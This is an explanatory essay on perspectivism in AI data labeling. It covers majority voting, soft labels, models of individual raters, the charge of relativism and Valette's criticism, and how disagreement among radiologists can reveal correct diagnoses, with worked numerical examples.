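# Objections to Perspectivism in Data Labeling: Relativism, Tasks with Right Answers and Entrenched Prejudice

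## What does it mean to preserve raters' disagreement?

Perspectivism about data is the view that when the people who label data for AI systems disagree, their separate judgments carry information and are worth keeping. Dataset builders usually reduce those judgments to one label per item and treat that label as correct. Perspectivists object to this reduction, at least for tasks such as spotting hate speech, where sensible people predictably differ. Some also object to it for medical diagnosis.

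Developers build most classifiers (programs that sort items into categories, such as spam filters) with supervised learning, which uses labeled data. A developer gives the program many examples, each labeled with the desired output, and training adjusts the program's settings until its outputs match the labels. For questions about language or images, the labels have usually come from raters, people the developer pays to judge one item after another.

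### How raters' labels become a dataset

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on text, breaks the labeling process into six steps. A team picks the items (say, 10,000 comments from a news site), defines what it is looking for, and writes down the permitted labels with guidelines for applying them. Several raters then label the items, and the team measures how much they agree. Finally, the team aggregates the labels, reducing those on each item to one, usually by majority vote. The result is called "ground truth" or the "gold standard".

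Those last two steps assume that each item has a single right reading. If it does, disagreement comes from careless raters or bad guidelines, and a team that sees low agreement will retrain its raters or tighten its instructions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that majority vote was still the standard practice. It also describes crowd workers who suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants, because a deviant answer can cost them the payment. Some of the agreement in existing datasets therefore reflects workers' need to get paid rather than shared judgment. The review also describes a newer shift from people writing labels to people checking labels that a model has proposed. People tend to approve a plausible suggestion when objecting takes more work, so a dataset built that way may have little disagreement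 left to preserve.

After labeling the items, the team trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. The labels in both parts were aggregated in the same way, so if aggregation removed something that mattered, the test score will not reflect the loss.

Chatbots also learn from raters, but less directly. Typically, a rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn high predicted scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Disagreement can be lost at either stage. If six in ten raters prefer reply A to reply B, a reward model that fits all ten picks will score A only a little higher, which reflects the split reasonably well, but further training still pushes the chatbot toward A.

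### One comment, ten raters

Suppose ten people judge a comment. Six call it "not hateful" and four call it "hateful".

Under majority vote, the comment enters the dataset as "not hateful", just as it would have if all ten raters had agreed. The dataset doesn't record how the vote split or who the four dissenters were. During training, a classifier outputs a probability p that the comment is hateful, and the standard penalty for an item labeled "not hateful" is −log(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as p does. Training therefore pushes the classifier toward certainty that the comment is not hateful, although four of the ten raters thought otherwise. At test time, a classifier that answers "not hateful" is scored as fully correct despite that disagreement.

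A soft label instead records the share of raters who chose each answer, here 0.6 "not hateful" and 0.4 "hateful". The penalty becomes −0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.4. Suppose one classifier puts the chance of hatefulness at 5% and another puts it at 40%. Against the majority label, their penalties are 0.05 and 0.51 (using natural logarithms). Against the soft label, they are 1.23 and 0.67, so the team's choice of label determines which classifier scores better.

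The soft label still doesn't show which raters gave which label. If a second comment also splits six to four, its soft label will be the same whether the same four raters objected or a different four did. The same four objecting both times would suggest that they share a stable view about this kind of remark, while a different four would suggest that the comments are just hard to read.

To tell them apart, a team has to keep disaggregated labels, one entry per rater, and model the raters themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes two main designs. In one, a shared component processes the text and each rater gets a separate output layer. In the other, the model represents each rater as a short list of numbers and combines it with its representation of the text. The second design works better when there are thousands of raters who each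 labeled only a few items. Either way, the model yields ten predictions for the comment. A team can compute the soft label or the majority vote from those predictions, but can't recover the predictions from either one.

Even so, a record of who chose each label doesn't show why they chose it. One of the four may have reacted to a slur while another misread a joke, and the record also includes anyone who clicked the wrong button. The model also describes the raters the team happened to hire, who may differ considerably from the people who will read the comment.

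A subtler problem with majority voting is that it can give opposite labels to two sentences with similar content, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) pointed out. This can easily happen when different raters handle different items. If another ten people rate a near-copy of the comment and split four to six, the dataset will contain essentially the same remark once as hateful and once as not, even though every rater may have applied a consistent standard.

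*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a compromise between using a single label and modeling every rater separately. Its method groups raters by how often they agree and models each group. This takes less computation than one model per rater and, in the paper's experiments, gave better results than either majority labels or separate models of individuals. As is common in this literature, the method still aggregates the raters' judgments, but at the final prediction instead of at the start.

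### Where the idea came from

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against the assumption that every item has one correct label, calling it the first of seven "myths" of human annotation, the second being that disagreement is bad. As evidence, they showed crowd workers sentences from medical texts and asked what relation each sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence said that patients who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a certain fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". The official definitions of the two relations differ, but neither experts nor laypeople could tell which one the sentence expressed.

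Disagreement also depended on the sentence. When a sentence stated plainly that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". When a sentence said that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus, the workers' answers varied. A team that discarded this disagreement would have lost a good measure of how clear each sentence was.

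To use this, Aroyo and Welty added up the workers' choices for each sentence and scored each relation by the cosine between that relation and the total. This score equals the number of votes for the relation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. For the ten-rater comment, if each rater picks one label, "not hateful" would get 6/√52, or 0.83, and "hateful" 4/√52, or 0.55. Unlike soft labels, these scores do not sum to one, but they are an early version of the same idea and also treat a contested item as contested in both training and testing.

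They wrote that outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative", but even at the origin of the idea, they didn't count every label. They screened their workers and classed as low quality anyone who kept disagreeing with the crowd without agreeing with any other worker.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), Basile, Cabitza and colleagues turned the complaint into a program they called data perspectivism and distinguished two versions of it. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile kept the distinction in a 2023 revision with the same title.

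Weak perspectivism means collecting many raters' judgments but still reducing them to one label. The reduction can be a weighted vote or a meeting at which experts discuss their views and someone writes down a joint conclusion. One weak method calls for at least twelve raters and keeps an item only if the majority is statistically significant. A six-to-four split would fail such a test, since ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided three times in four. Weak perspectivism can therefore discard the items on which people disagree.

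Strong perspectivism means keeping the separate judgments through training or evaluation. The easiest way is to copy each item once per label, so the example comment appears ten times in the training data, six times as "not hateful" and four times as "hateful". Other ways include using soft labels and modeling individual raters. Basile and colleagues say that which of the two versions of perspectivism suits a task depends on where the task falls on what they call the intersubjectivity spectrum, which is roughly how much people's judgments tend to agree.

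The line between weak and strong perspectivism is blurry. Under the standard penalty, ten copies of an item with split labels add up to exactly ten times the soft-label penalty, so copying and soft labels teach a classifier the same thing. Yet the 2021 paper's summary of methods lists copying as weak and soft-label training as strong, while its main text presents copying as strong. Frenda and colleagues define weak perspectivism differently, as collecting and analyzing separate labels, without reducing them to one. The 2021 definition is more useful for judging the objections, because under it a weak perspectivist ends up with ordinary single-label data, so someone who dislikes preserving disagreement has little to object to.

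### The case for keeping disagreement

Cabitza and colleagues give six benefits of preserving disagreement. Some are practical. For example, disagreement marks borderline cases, so decision-makers can avoid trusting the machine too much on them. Other benefits concern what majority labels represent, since a "gold standard" built from them may closely match the judgments of almost no individual rater. In a radiology study that they cite, thirteen experts diagnosed 427 images, and no radiologist matched the majority diagnosis in more than 89% of cases. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

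According to the fairness argument, which carries the most moral weight, a majority vote adopts the views of the largest group in the rater pool and presents them as objective. Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable people in Chicago, in which student raters consistently underestimated aggression, flagging fewer posts than members of the community did. In a pool of two community members and eight students, a majority vote will rarely reflect what the community members know.

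This is a good argument, but it uses "minority" in two senses. The outvoted raters in the Chicago case matter because they understand the posts. In the ten-rater example, the four who said "hateful" may belong to the group that the comment attacks, in which case the argument fully applies to them. If the split were reversed, though, the outvoted four could be people who see nothing wrong with a slur, and a procedure that keeps every label would keep theirs too. The fairness argument depends on who the dissenters are, but strong perspectivism, as Basile and colleagues define it, does not require finding that out.

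Perspectivist models may also predict dissenters of any kind poorly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several classes of these models on a large collection of datasets with graded ratings. They found that the models generally predict best the raters who tend to agree with others. They did not find that the models predicted raters who had supplied more labels significantly better. Keeping a dissenter's labels in the data evidently does not guarantee that the model will learn them. Xu and Jurgens add that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without specifying what result would count as fair.

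The 2021 and 2023 papers also cite reports that models trained on separate labels predict better, and later work gives these reports partial support. The multi-rater model in *Dealing with Disagreements* matched or beat its baselines on seven subjective tasks, and its uncertainty tracked the raters' disagreement more closely than conventional estimates did. *Beyond Majority Voting* also reports gains. Results on sexism in Arabic dialects are less encouraging. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), training on soft labels or on individual raters changed which comments the predictions got right, judged against the raters' own labels, more than it changed how closely the predictions matched the raters overall. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, by between 0.01 and 0.08 on a scale where 0.5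 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking large language models to imitate particular raters from a few examples did not reliably reproduce those raters' labels better than asking for a plain verdict.

Which model is "better" also depends on the labels used to test it. Frenda and colleagues note that some researchers train on disaggregated labels and then test against aggregated ones, while others test against each rater's own labels. Soft labels offer a third target, and *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) proposes evaluation metrics for them. A model can score higher than another on one target and lower on a different one, as happened with the two classifiers above. A high score on any of these targets means that the model predicts what raters said, not that the raters were right.

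### Three objections that the founding papers do not list

Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge three shortcomings: using several raters per item takes money and time, standard machine-learning methods are poorly suited to multiple labels, and validation is harder without a single answer to check against. All three are engineering problems, and neither relativism nor prejudice is among them. In their research agenda, they do call for models that can separate subjectivity from error and for ways to detect bias among raters, but they present these as promising future work rather than reasons to hesitate.

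There are three deeper objections to keeping every rater's view. First, it dignifies bigotry, because it seems to give a racist's label the same standing as anyone else's. Second, it obscures the correct answer in tasks that have one, where an outvoted label may simply be wrong. Third, a system must often give a single answer, so someone eventually has to settle the disagreement preserved in the data.

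The force of these objections depends on what happens to the labels. Collecting separate labels is hard to object to on any of these grounds. A stored bigoted label harms few people and may help a researcher find out how common the bigotry is, and a stored mistake can help a team find a confusing guideline. Training on soft labels is easier to object to, because bigoted and careless raters then influence what the classifier learns in proportion to their numbers. The demand for a single answer hardly applies to either stage, since a model can learn a 60–40 split, but it does apply when someone has to act on the labels. The site that asked the ten raters must leave the comment up, take it down or do something in between, such as attaching a warning, and any of these choices will go against the judgment of some raters.

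## Does preserving every view amount to relativism?

The worry that perspectivism dignifies bigotry draws on a broader charge, that perspectivism about data is really relativism, the view that whether a judgment is correct depends on a standpoint, with no neutral way to rank standpoints. As an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. Perspectivists deny that an item has a single correct label.
2. When raters' labels conflict, perspectivists must therefore hold that those labels are equally correct.
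3. Perspectivists therefore cannot call any label wrong.

Relativism would be a problem for perspectivists even if no rater were bigoted. They argue that majority labels for comments are often wrong, which they couldn't do if they accepted that no label is wrong.

Perspectivists' own wording invites the charge of relativism. Cabitza and colleagues write that "full objectivity is a mirage". In their preface to the *Proceedings of NLPerspectives* (2024), the organizers of a workshop on perspectivism describe tasks in which several points of view "may be equally valid". *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains subjectivity as the existence of multiple valid ground truths. The name adds to the impression, because perspectivists in the philosophy of science hold that scientific knowledge is historically or culturally situated, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism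 in Science*. But a team can keep its raters' labels separate without taking any view on whether scientific knowledge is situated in this way.

Denying that an item has a single correct label can also mean several things, most of them harmless. A critic of majority voting may believe that a comment has a correct label but that voting is a bad way to find it. Cabitza and colleagues partly argue this way when they complain that most raters can get a complex item wrong while the real experts are a minority, since raters can only be wrong if there is a right answer. Another critic may think the question is badly posed. If "hateful" can mean either "meant to wound" or "likely to wound", a comment may have no single label even though each of the two clearer questions may have one answer. Only someone who thinks that even a fully specified question has no answer apart from the raters' own standards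 has started toward relativism.

The "mirage" remark doesn't go that far. Cabitza and colleagues justify it by saying that conditions and context affect every judgment, even one made by a sensor. This is true, but how a judgment was made is a separate question from what would make it correct. A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high, but the air still has a temperature. The passage also denies that anything is totally subjective, because people share a language and a culture.

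### What relativism adds to disagreement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still struggle to agree on what relativism is. Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva's book *Relativism* (2020) offers a useful breakdown into six commitments, which Pérez-Navarro (2022), in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?*, quotes and then partly disputes. Applied to judgments about whether comments are hateful, they are:

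- Nonabsolutism: no such judgment holds for all times, places and cultures.
- Dependence: whether such a judgment is correct depends on something else, such as a culture's or a person's standard of offense.
- Multiplicity: there are several such standards, and they give several verdicts.
- Incompatibility: the standards genuinely conflict, and so do the verdicts.
- Equal validity: the conflicting verdicts are equally valid.
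- Nonneutrality: no neutral criterion can decide between the standards.

Baghramian and Coliva say that none of the first four commitments by itself makes someone a relativist. They think equal validity follows from nonneutrality together with the rejection of absolutism.

Perspectivists often accept dependence and multiplicity for subjective tasks, but incompatibility is less clear. *Whose Values?* (2025) studies which basic human values people see expressed in social media posts. It describes the labels as calibrated to each individual's behavior, with no single correct answer that everyone agrees with. If a label partly reports how a post looks from one person's perspective, two different labels may not conflict. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, gives the example of one person who says "I am cold" and another who says "I am not cold". They don't disagree, since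 each is talking about themselves. Likewise, ten raters who answer "Does this comment offend you?" can all be right because each is answering a question about their own reaction, and the charge of relativism arises only when the question is about the comment itself.

Even then, the charge of relativism depends on the claim that all views are equally valid, and keeping every label doesn't imply that claim. A court clerk files the testimony of both sides without believing both witnesses. Nor does equal validity obviously follow from nonneutrality, since having no neutral way to rank two views is different from finding them equally good. Some philosophers who call themselves relativists don't claim that all views are equally valid. Ashton (2020), who argues for a "non-silly" relativism, defines epistemic relativism as the view that different standards of justification apply, or can apply, in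 different times, places and cultures. This definition doesn't imply that the standards are equally good.

### Can a relativist call a label wrong?

Suppose that Alice labels a comment "hateful", Beth labels it "not hateful", and relativism about hatefulness is true. Pérez-Navarro's argument implies that a relativist who considers the matter has to side with one of them. In his own example, Alice and Beth contradict each other about whether abortion is wrong. To declare both of them right, the relativist would need a rule such as "a moral claim is true if it fits the speaker's own moral standard". Anyone who knew the two women's standards would have to accept the rule's verdict, whatever their own morals, so the rule would be a neutral criterion, which nonneutrality excludes. The relativist must therefore judge by her own standard and agree with either Alice or Beth. On this view, equal validity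 contradicts relativism instead of following from it.

Pérez-Navarro still leaves room for faultless disagreement, in which neither party is at fault relative to her own context. A relativist who sides with Alice can say that Beth is wrong, but also that she is right by her own standard. Pérez-Navarro thinks this is all a tolerant person needs, and that it removes the fear that relativism would force people to suspend judgment on serious questions.

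His argument depends on reading nonneutrality as the claim that nobody can assess anything from outside their own point of view. Baghramian and Coliva say only that no neutral criterion can settle conflicts between frameworks, which is a weaker claim. Someone could accept it and still hold, from within her own very tolerant framework, that other frameworks are as good as hers. That position is coherent, but it is a further moral view that she would have to defend, and storing ten labels instead of one doesn't commit a team to it.

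Baghramian and Coliva object to faultless disagreement itself. They argue that either someone is at fault or Alice and Beth don't really disagree. MacFarlane tries to escape this dilemma with an example about taste. One person says that licorice is tasty and another denies it. Suppose the same proposition can be true relative to one person's taste and false relative to the other's, and that an assertion is correct if it is true relative to the speaker's taste. Then both people have spoken correctly. Their correctness is absolute, so each must grant that the other made no mistake. MacFarlane doesn't consider this real disagreement, because real disagreement requires thinking that the other person is wrong.

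He therefore makes accuracy relative to whoever is assessing the assertion. An assertion of a proposition p in context c1 is accurate, as assessed from context c2, if and only if p is true as used at c1 and assessed from c2. The two people can now agree that at most one of their assertions is accurate but disagree about which one.

The two accounts differ when someone's standards change. MacFarlane proposes that people should assert only what is accurate as assessed from their current context, and should retract earlier assertions that are inaccurate as assessed from that context. Suppose a rater labels a joke "not hateful" in January, and by June she considers such jokes hateful, though she has learned nothing new about this one. If her January standard determines whether the label is correct, the label was correct and can stand. On MacFarlane's account, she should withdraw it. Dataset builders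 who accepted his view would therefore have a reason to let raters revise old labels, which they would not have if they treated the January label as "true for her".

Baghramian and Coliva reply that MacFarlane has preserved disagreement by giving up equal validity, since each assessor now treats the other party as mistaken. MacFarlane answers that an assertion can be correct in two senses. Alice can accept that Beth followed the rules for making assertions, even if Beth's assertion is inaccurate as Alice assesses it. He accepts equal validity if it means only that both parties were entitled to say what they said. But he concedes that no view that preserves disagreement can also hold that neither party may think the other wrong. He adds that people can still disagree after they stop arguing, as he and a neighbor do about climate change.

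The charge's final step therefore fails even against relativists like these, who can still call a racist's label wrong. But they can't show him that it is wrong by a standard he is bound to accept, and he can call their labels wrong in the same sense. An objector may say that this equal standing is what she wanted to deny him. That is a reasonable complaint against relativism about hate speech, but not against storing his label, because relativists would lack such a standard even if the label were deleted.

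### Does relativism refute itself?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Relativism* describes two objections Plato made to relativism that critics still use. Protagoras held that each person is the "measure" of what is. Plato replied that this would make everyone infallible, which is absurd because when two people make incompatible predictions, events will prove one of them wrong. He also argued that the doctrine refutes itself, because if Protagoras is right, people who think he is wrong are right too.

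Relativists have answers to the self-refutation objection. *Paradox and Relativism* argues that a radical relativism about everything can be coherent if it uses assessment sensitivity, MacFarlane's idea that accuracy varies with the assessor. The paper defends only the position's coherence, not its plausibility. In *Relativism, Truth and Implicit Commitments*, Westacott (2000) answers a related objection, that relativists contradict themselves by arguing for their view. He replies that an action commits someone to a belief only if the action would make no sense without that belief. For example, a relativist might argue to persuade people who share her standards, which makes sense without any absolute truths.

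Relativism limited to offensiveness avoids the problem more easily. The claim "offensiveness is relative" is not a judgment about whether any comment is offensive, so it doesn't apply to itself.

Perspectivists who make broader claims still face two difficulties. First, Plato's point about infallibility counts against anyone who holds that every label is true for the rater who gave it, because some labels are in effect predictions, such as a diagnosis that a later biopsy could prove wrong. Second, perspectivists make claims of their own, for instance that models trained on separate labels predict better or that majority votes misrepresent minorities, and they present these claims as true for skeptics too. Aroyo and Welty wrote that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, yet they presumably wanted people who disagreed with them to accept their experimental results.

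### Three readings of a stored label

Much of the dispute depends on what a label in a dataset means. One example is the label from any one of the six raters who called the earlier comment "not hateful", while four others called it "hateful".

On the most modest reading, a label of "not hateful" records only that a particular rater chose it for a particular comment under particular instructions. The record is true if the rater did choose that label, and it implies nothing about the comment. This holds even if the rater is racist, because the record is only a fact about the rater. Ten records of different choices can all be true together, so this reading raises no question of relativism.

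A team can also treat the entry as evidence about the comment. Suppose the team has fixed a definition of "hateful", the comment is equally likely to meet it or not, and each rater independently judges correctly 70% of the time. Each label then multiplies the odds in favor of the rater's choice by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Four of the "not hateful" labels cancel the four "hateful" ones. The two remaining "not hateful" labels give odds of 49 to 9, or about an 84% chance, that the comment is not hateful.

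Now suppose that the four dissenters know the community under discussion and are right 80% of the time, while the other six are right 60% of the time. The same ten labels now favor "hateful" by about 22 to 1. A rater who is right only half the time doesn't change the odds. A team that treats labels as evidence can therefore keep all ten and still give some of them no weight, but it has to assume that the comment has a correct label.

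On a third reading, the entry records what is true for that rater, that the comment is not hateful *for her*. This reading invites the charge of relativism because it makes every sincere label correct, including a racist's, and puts them all on the same footing. A rater can be wrong only by misreporting her own view, for example by clicking the wrong button.

Perspectivists do recognize more errors than that. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* refers to multiple valid ground truths, but it also describes errors that arise when a rater is misinformed, misreads the guidelines or loses concentration. Cabitza and colleagues call for models that can separate subjectivity from error, which would make little sense if every label were true for its rater.

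Perspectivist methods don't need the third reading either. Storing separate labels only requires treating them as records, and a model of an individual rater predicts what that rater would choose. Soft labels are easier to misread. In the example, the soft label gives "hateful" 0.4 in both cases, but the chance that the comment is hateful is about 16% if the raters are equally good and about 96% if the dissenters know more. The 0.4 is the share of raters who chose "hateful", so a developer who treats it as the probability that the comment is hateful is confusing a record of the raters' choices with evidence about the comment.

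### Can low agreement show that no answer is correct?

Cabitza and colleagues treat objectivity and subjectivity as the ideal extremes of an intersubjectivity spectrum, which no real task reaches. They expect low agreement toward the subjective end, either because the phenomenon is complex and ambiguous or because judging it takes experience, commitment and competence.

The spectrum may help a team choose a method, but it groups tasks where people disagree because there is no right answer, such as judging a song, with tasks where they disagree because the right answer is hard to see, such as reading a scan.

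Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, can't distinguish these cases, because it can be low even when every item has a correct answer. To calculate it, we subtract the share of agreement expected by chance from the share of items on which raters agree, then divide by the largest value this difference could reach. Suppose two doctors examine many scans, half of which show a tumor, and each is independently right 75% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of scans. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is 0.125/0.5, or 0.25, about as low as some published figures for medical experts.

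Now suppose that people rate songs as good or bad, and that half the songs please 75% of listeners while the other half please 25%. Two listeners picked at random will also agree 62.5% of the time, and kappa will again be 0.25. The two tables of labels could be identical, so no statistic computed from the labels alone could show which task had correct answers. High agreement doesn't show that a task has correct answers either, because ten raters who share a prejudice can agree perfectly.

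Low agreement therefore can't support the first step of the charge, and perspectivists shouldn't use it to support their own position either. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement (observable variation in labels), subjectivity (dependence on a rater's perspective) and reliability (a rater's consistency, whatever her stance). It adds that disagreement can come from conceptual difficulty and doesn't necessarily mean raters are incompetent. These distinctions alone don't tell a team which of the three it has. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls the boundary between tasks that suit a single ground truth and tasks that don't "poorly defined".

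### Valette's criticism: sincerity is not truth

The workshop volume *Proceedings of NLPerspectives*, whose preface refers to equally valid viewpoints, also contains a sharp attack on perspectivism. In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Mathieu Valette argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. He likens their position to the postmodern idea that there are many truths, all equal, which he says many authors blame for post-truth politics and pseudoscience.

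He immediately concedes that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths, only several interpretations that reflect raters' opinions. This greatly weakens the comparison, because believing that readers can reasonably differ over whether a joke is hateful gives no one a reason to doubt vaccines.

Valette's more careful argument is about the word "truth". Aroyo and Welty announced a "new theory of truth", but he points out that they were writing about how to label text and that only the first of their seven myths concerns truth. He says their method captures opinion, or what might be called sincerity, which belongs to the rater's psychology and not to the text. He allows that truth can be at issue when people label linguistic norms. For example, if speakers of a language with few resources assign words to different parts of speech, their differences may reveal how they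 perceive the norm rather than their personal sensibilities.

Valette argues that if sincere reactions are what matters, a team should also want to know the rater's state of mind, including whether she was tired, hungry or worried about the future. Perspectivists recommend recruiting raters with varied origins, cultures and skills, but he sees no reason to consider only those traits. In his view, they have given up annotating texts and begun annotating annotators, and they make discrimination measurable without fighting it. He also thinks that they neglect the conditions of the work, which is repetitive and badly paid, and that these conditions may cause some of the variation they prize.

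Valette is right that "she sincerely finds this harmless" doesn't imply "this is harmless". His distinction counts against treating a label as a truth for its rater, but not against treating it as a record. It also helps a team that treats labels as evidence, because a label given at the end of an exhausting shift should carry less weight. If anything, he gives the labels too much credit, because the crowd workers Munir and colleagues describe supply insincere ones, guessing what the client wants in order to get paid.

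His alternative is to build collections of text more carefully and rely less on piecemeal labeling. He suggests gathering all the tweets of a known habitual hater instead of a sample of openly hateful tweets, and using texts that come with their own annotations, such as reviews with ratings. These may well be better ways to work, but they still depend on opinion. A three-star rating records what the reviewer thought of a film, and someone has to judge who counts as a habitual hater.

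### Disagreement as evidence

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) defends preserving disagreement on grounds that a relativist would find hard to share. It distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how reliable someone's evidence or reasoning about it is. A biopsy result is first-order evidence about a tumor. Learning that an equally qualified colleague read the same biopsy differently is higher-order evidence, and often a reason to be less confident.

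Disagreement in a dataset can work the same way. If a developer is confident that a classifier handles a certain kind of post well, and then learns that raters disagreed sharply about such posts, she should, other things being equal, trust the classifier less. She can't learn of that disagreement from a dataset that contains only majority labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. In one of their examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues miss the risk, so a majority vote would discard the one correct judgment.

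Her dissent is valuable because she is right. More generally, disagreement can lower someone's confidence only if there is something to be mistaken about. A person who likes licorice doesn't become less sure that she likes it when she learns that her neighbor doesn't. So this defense of keeping disagreement assumes that some answers are better than others. Critics who charge perspectivists with relativism say they must deny this.

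It also gives a team grounds for treating labels unequally. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority position deserves preserving. If a rater's explanation shows that she lacked evidence or reasoned badly, her judgment should count for less. If several people reach the same conclusion by different reliable routes, that conclusion may deserve more weight. They apply a similar rule to what an AI system shows users. When competing views are equally justified, a balanced presentation may be best, but when there is a justified consensus, giving each side equal space would give outlying views too much weight.

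This defense requires much more than separate labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that the main benefits of disagreement come when people exchange reasons and respond to one another, whereas most labeling projects keep raters apart and record only the label each one chooses. A label from an unknown person is weak evidence. Their argument also applies only to disputes where there is something to find out. If two raters know all the same facts, reason equally well and still differ over how much rudeness a forum should tolerate, there may be no further answer that their disagreement could point to. The reason for keeping both labels would then have to be fairness to both raters.

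## What should happen when a task has a right answer?

If a scan shows a tumor, a radiologist who labels it "healthy" has made a mistake, and fairness to the radiologist doesn't justify training a classifier on that label. The same is true when a rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button. Perspectivists can't avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to jokes and insults, because Cabitza and colleagues also recommend it for medical decisions. A patient wants to know whether she has cancer, and disagreement among doctors matters to her only if it helps answer that question.

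### How soft labels can reward mistakes

Suppose a scan is healthy but 30% of raters label it "tumor", so its soft label is 0.7 "healthy" and 0.3 "tumor". One way to score a classifier is to subtract the soft label from its output for each answer, square the two differences and add them. Lower scores are better. A classifier that correctly gives "healthy" a probability of 1 scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)², or 0.18. A classifier that reproduces the raters' split scores 0. Even a classifier that outputs 0.5 for each answer, favoring neither, scores 0.08, which is better than the correct classifier's score.

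Other measures have the same problem. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* lists common ones, such as mean absolute error and Kullback–Leibler divergence, and all of them give their best score to an output that matches the share of raters who chose each label. The logarithmic penalty that developers use in training is even harsher, since it becomes infinite if a classifier gives zero probability to a label that any rater chose.

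The harm depends on how people use the output. A doctor who only checks which label has the larger share will still see "healthy". But suppose a hospital orders a biopsy whenever the classifier puts the chance of a tumor above 10%. A classifier that copies the raters will output 30%, which is the share of raters who said "tumor", not the chance that the scan shows one. The hospital will treat the 30% as that chance, and a healthy patient will get a biopsy.

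A perspectivist can reply that copying the raters is correct when the goal is to predict how they will label. A hospital may want to know which scans its doctors tend to misread, so that it can arrange a second reading. Cabitza and colleagues count models that learn typical human errors among the benefits of perspectivism. A model that predicts doctors' mistakes is useful for this purpose, but it shouldn't also be used for diagnosis.

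Majority labels solve the scoring problem in this example but make it worse in others. Suppose the scan does show a tumor and 70% of raters miss it. A classifier that correctly gives "tumor" a probability of 1 scores 0.98 against the soft label and 2 against the majority label. A score of 2 is the worst possible.

Errors in test labels also distort ordinary accuracy figures. *The Elephant in the Machine* (2020) gives the example of a model that matches 98% of its test labels when only 85% of those labels are right. Multiplying the two gives a real accuracy of about 83%, so the model is wrong about one time in six. If there are only two possible labels, the real accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 87%, depending on whether the model differs from the test labels that are right or those that are wrong.

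### How conflicting labels can reveal the right answer

Disagreement can help a team find the right answer, which is the best reply to the objection. Suppose three radiologists independently judge scans, half of which show tumors. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana labels one scan "tumor", while Ben and Carl label it "healthy".

If the scan shows a tumor, the probability of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If the scan is healthy, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. A tumor is therefore four times as likely as a healthy scan, which makes its probability 0.8, even though the majority voted "healthy". A majority vote among the three would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for Ana, so the hospital would do better to follow Ana alone.

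Whether weighting votes by accuracy gives the right label depends on how the weights are calculated. *As if sand were stone* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2020) defines a weighted vote that adds up the accuracies of the raters behind each label. Here "healthy" would win by 1.2 to 0.9, which is the wrong result. The correct weight for a rater is the logarithm of the odds that she is right, which is about 2.2 for Ana and 0.41 for each of the others. With these weights, it would take six raters like Ben to outvote Ana.

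The probability of a tumor also depends on how common tumors are among the scans. If only one scan in ten shows a tumor, the same three labels give a probability of 31% instead of 80%. A team that screens the general public should therefore interpret the same disagreement differently from a team that sees only patients with symptoms.

Someone who believes that every scan has exactly one right label therefore has good reason to record who gave each label. But this is an argument for weak perspectivism, since the hospital still ends up with one label per scan. It doesn't support training on the raw shares, which in this case would teach the classifier to favor "healthy" by two to one.

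### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The calculation assumed that the hospital already knew how accurate its radiologists were. It could test them, or compare their labels with later results such as biopsies. When neither is possible, it can use a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 and that, according to Xu and Jurgens, underpins many later ones. The method estimates the raters' accuracies and the right labels together, from disaggregated labels alone:

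1. Make a first guess at the right label for each item, for instance from the raters' votes.
2. Treating those guesses as true, estimate how often each rater says "tumor" when there is one and how often she says it when there isn't.
3. Use these rates, and an estimate of how common tumors are, to recalculate the probability of a tumor in each scan, much as in Ana's case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

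Estimating two rates for each rater is useful because a cautious doctor may miss few tumors but raise many false alarms. Her "healthy" labels then deserve more trust than her "tumor" labels.

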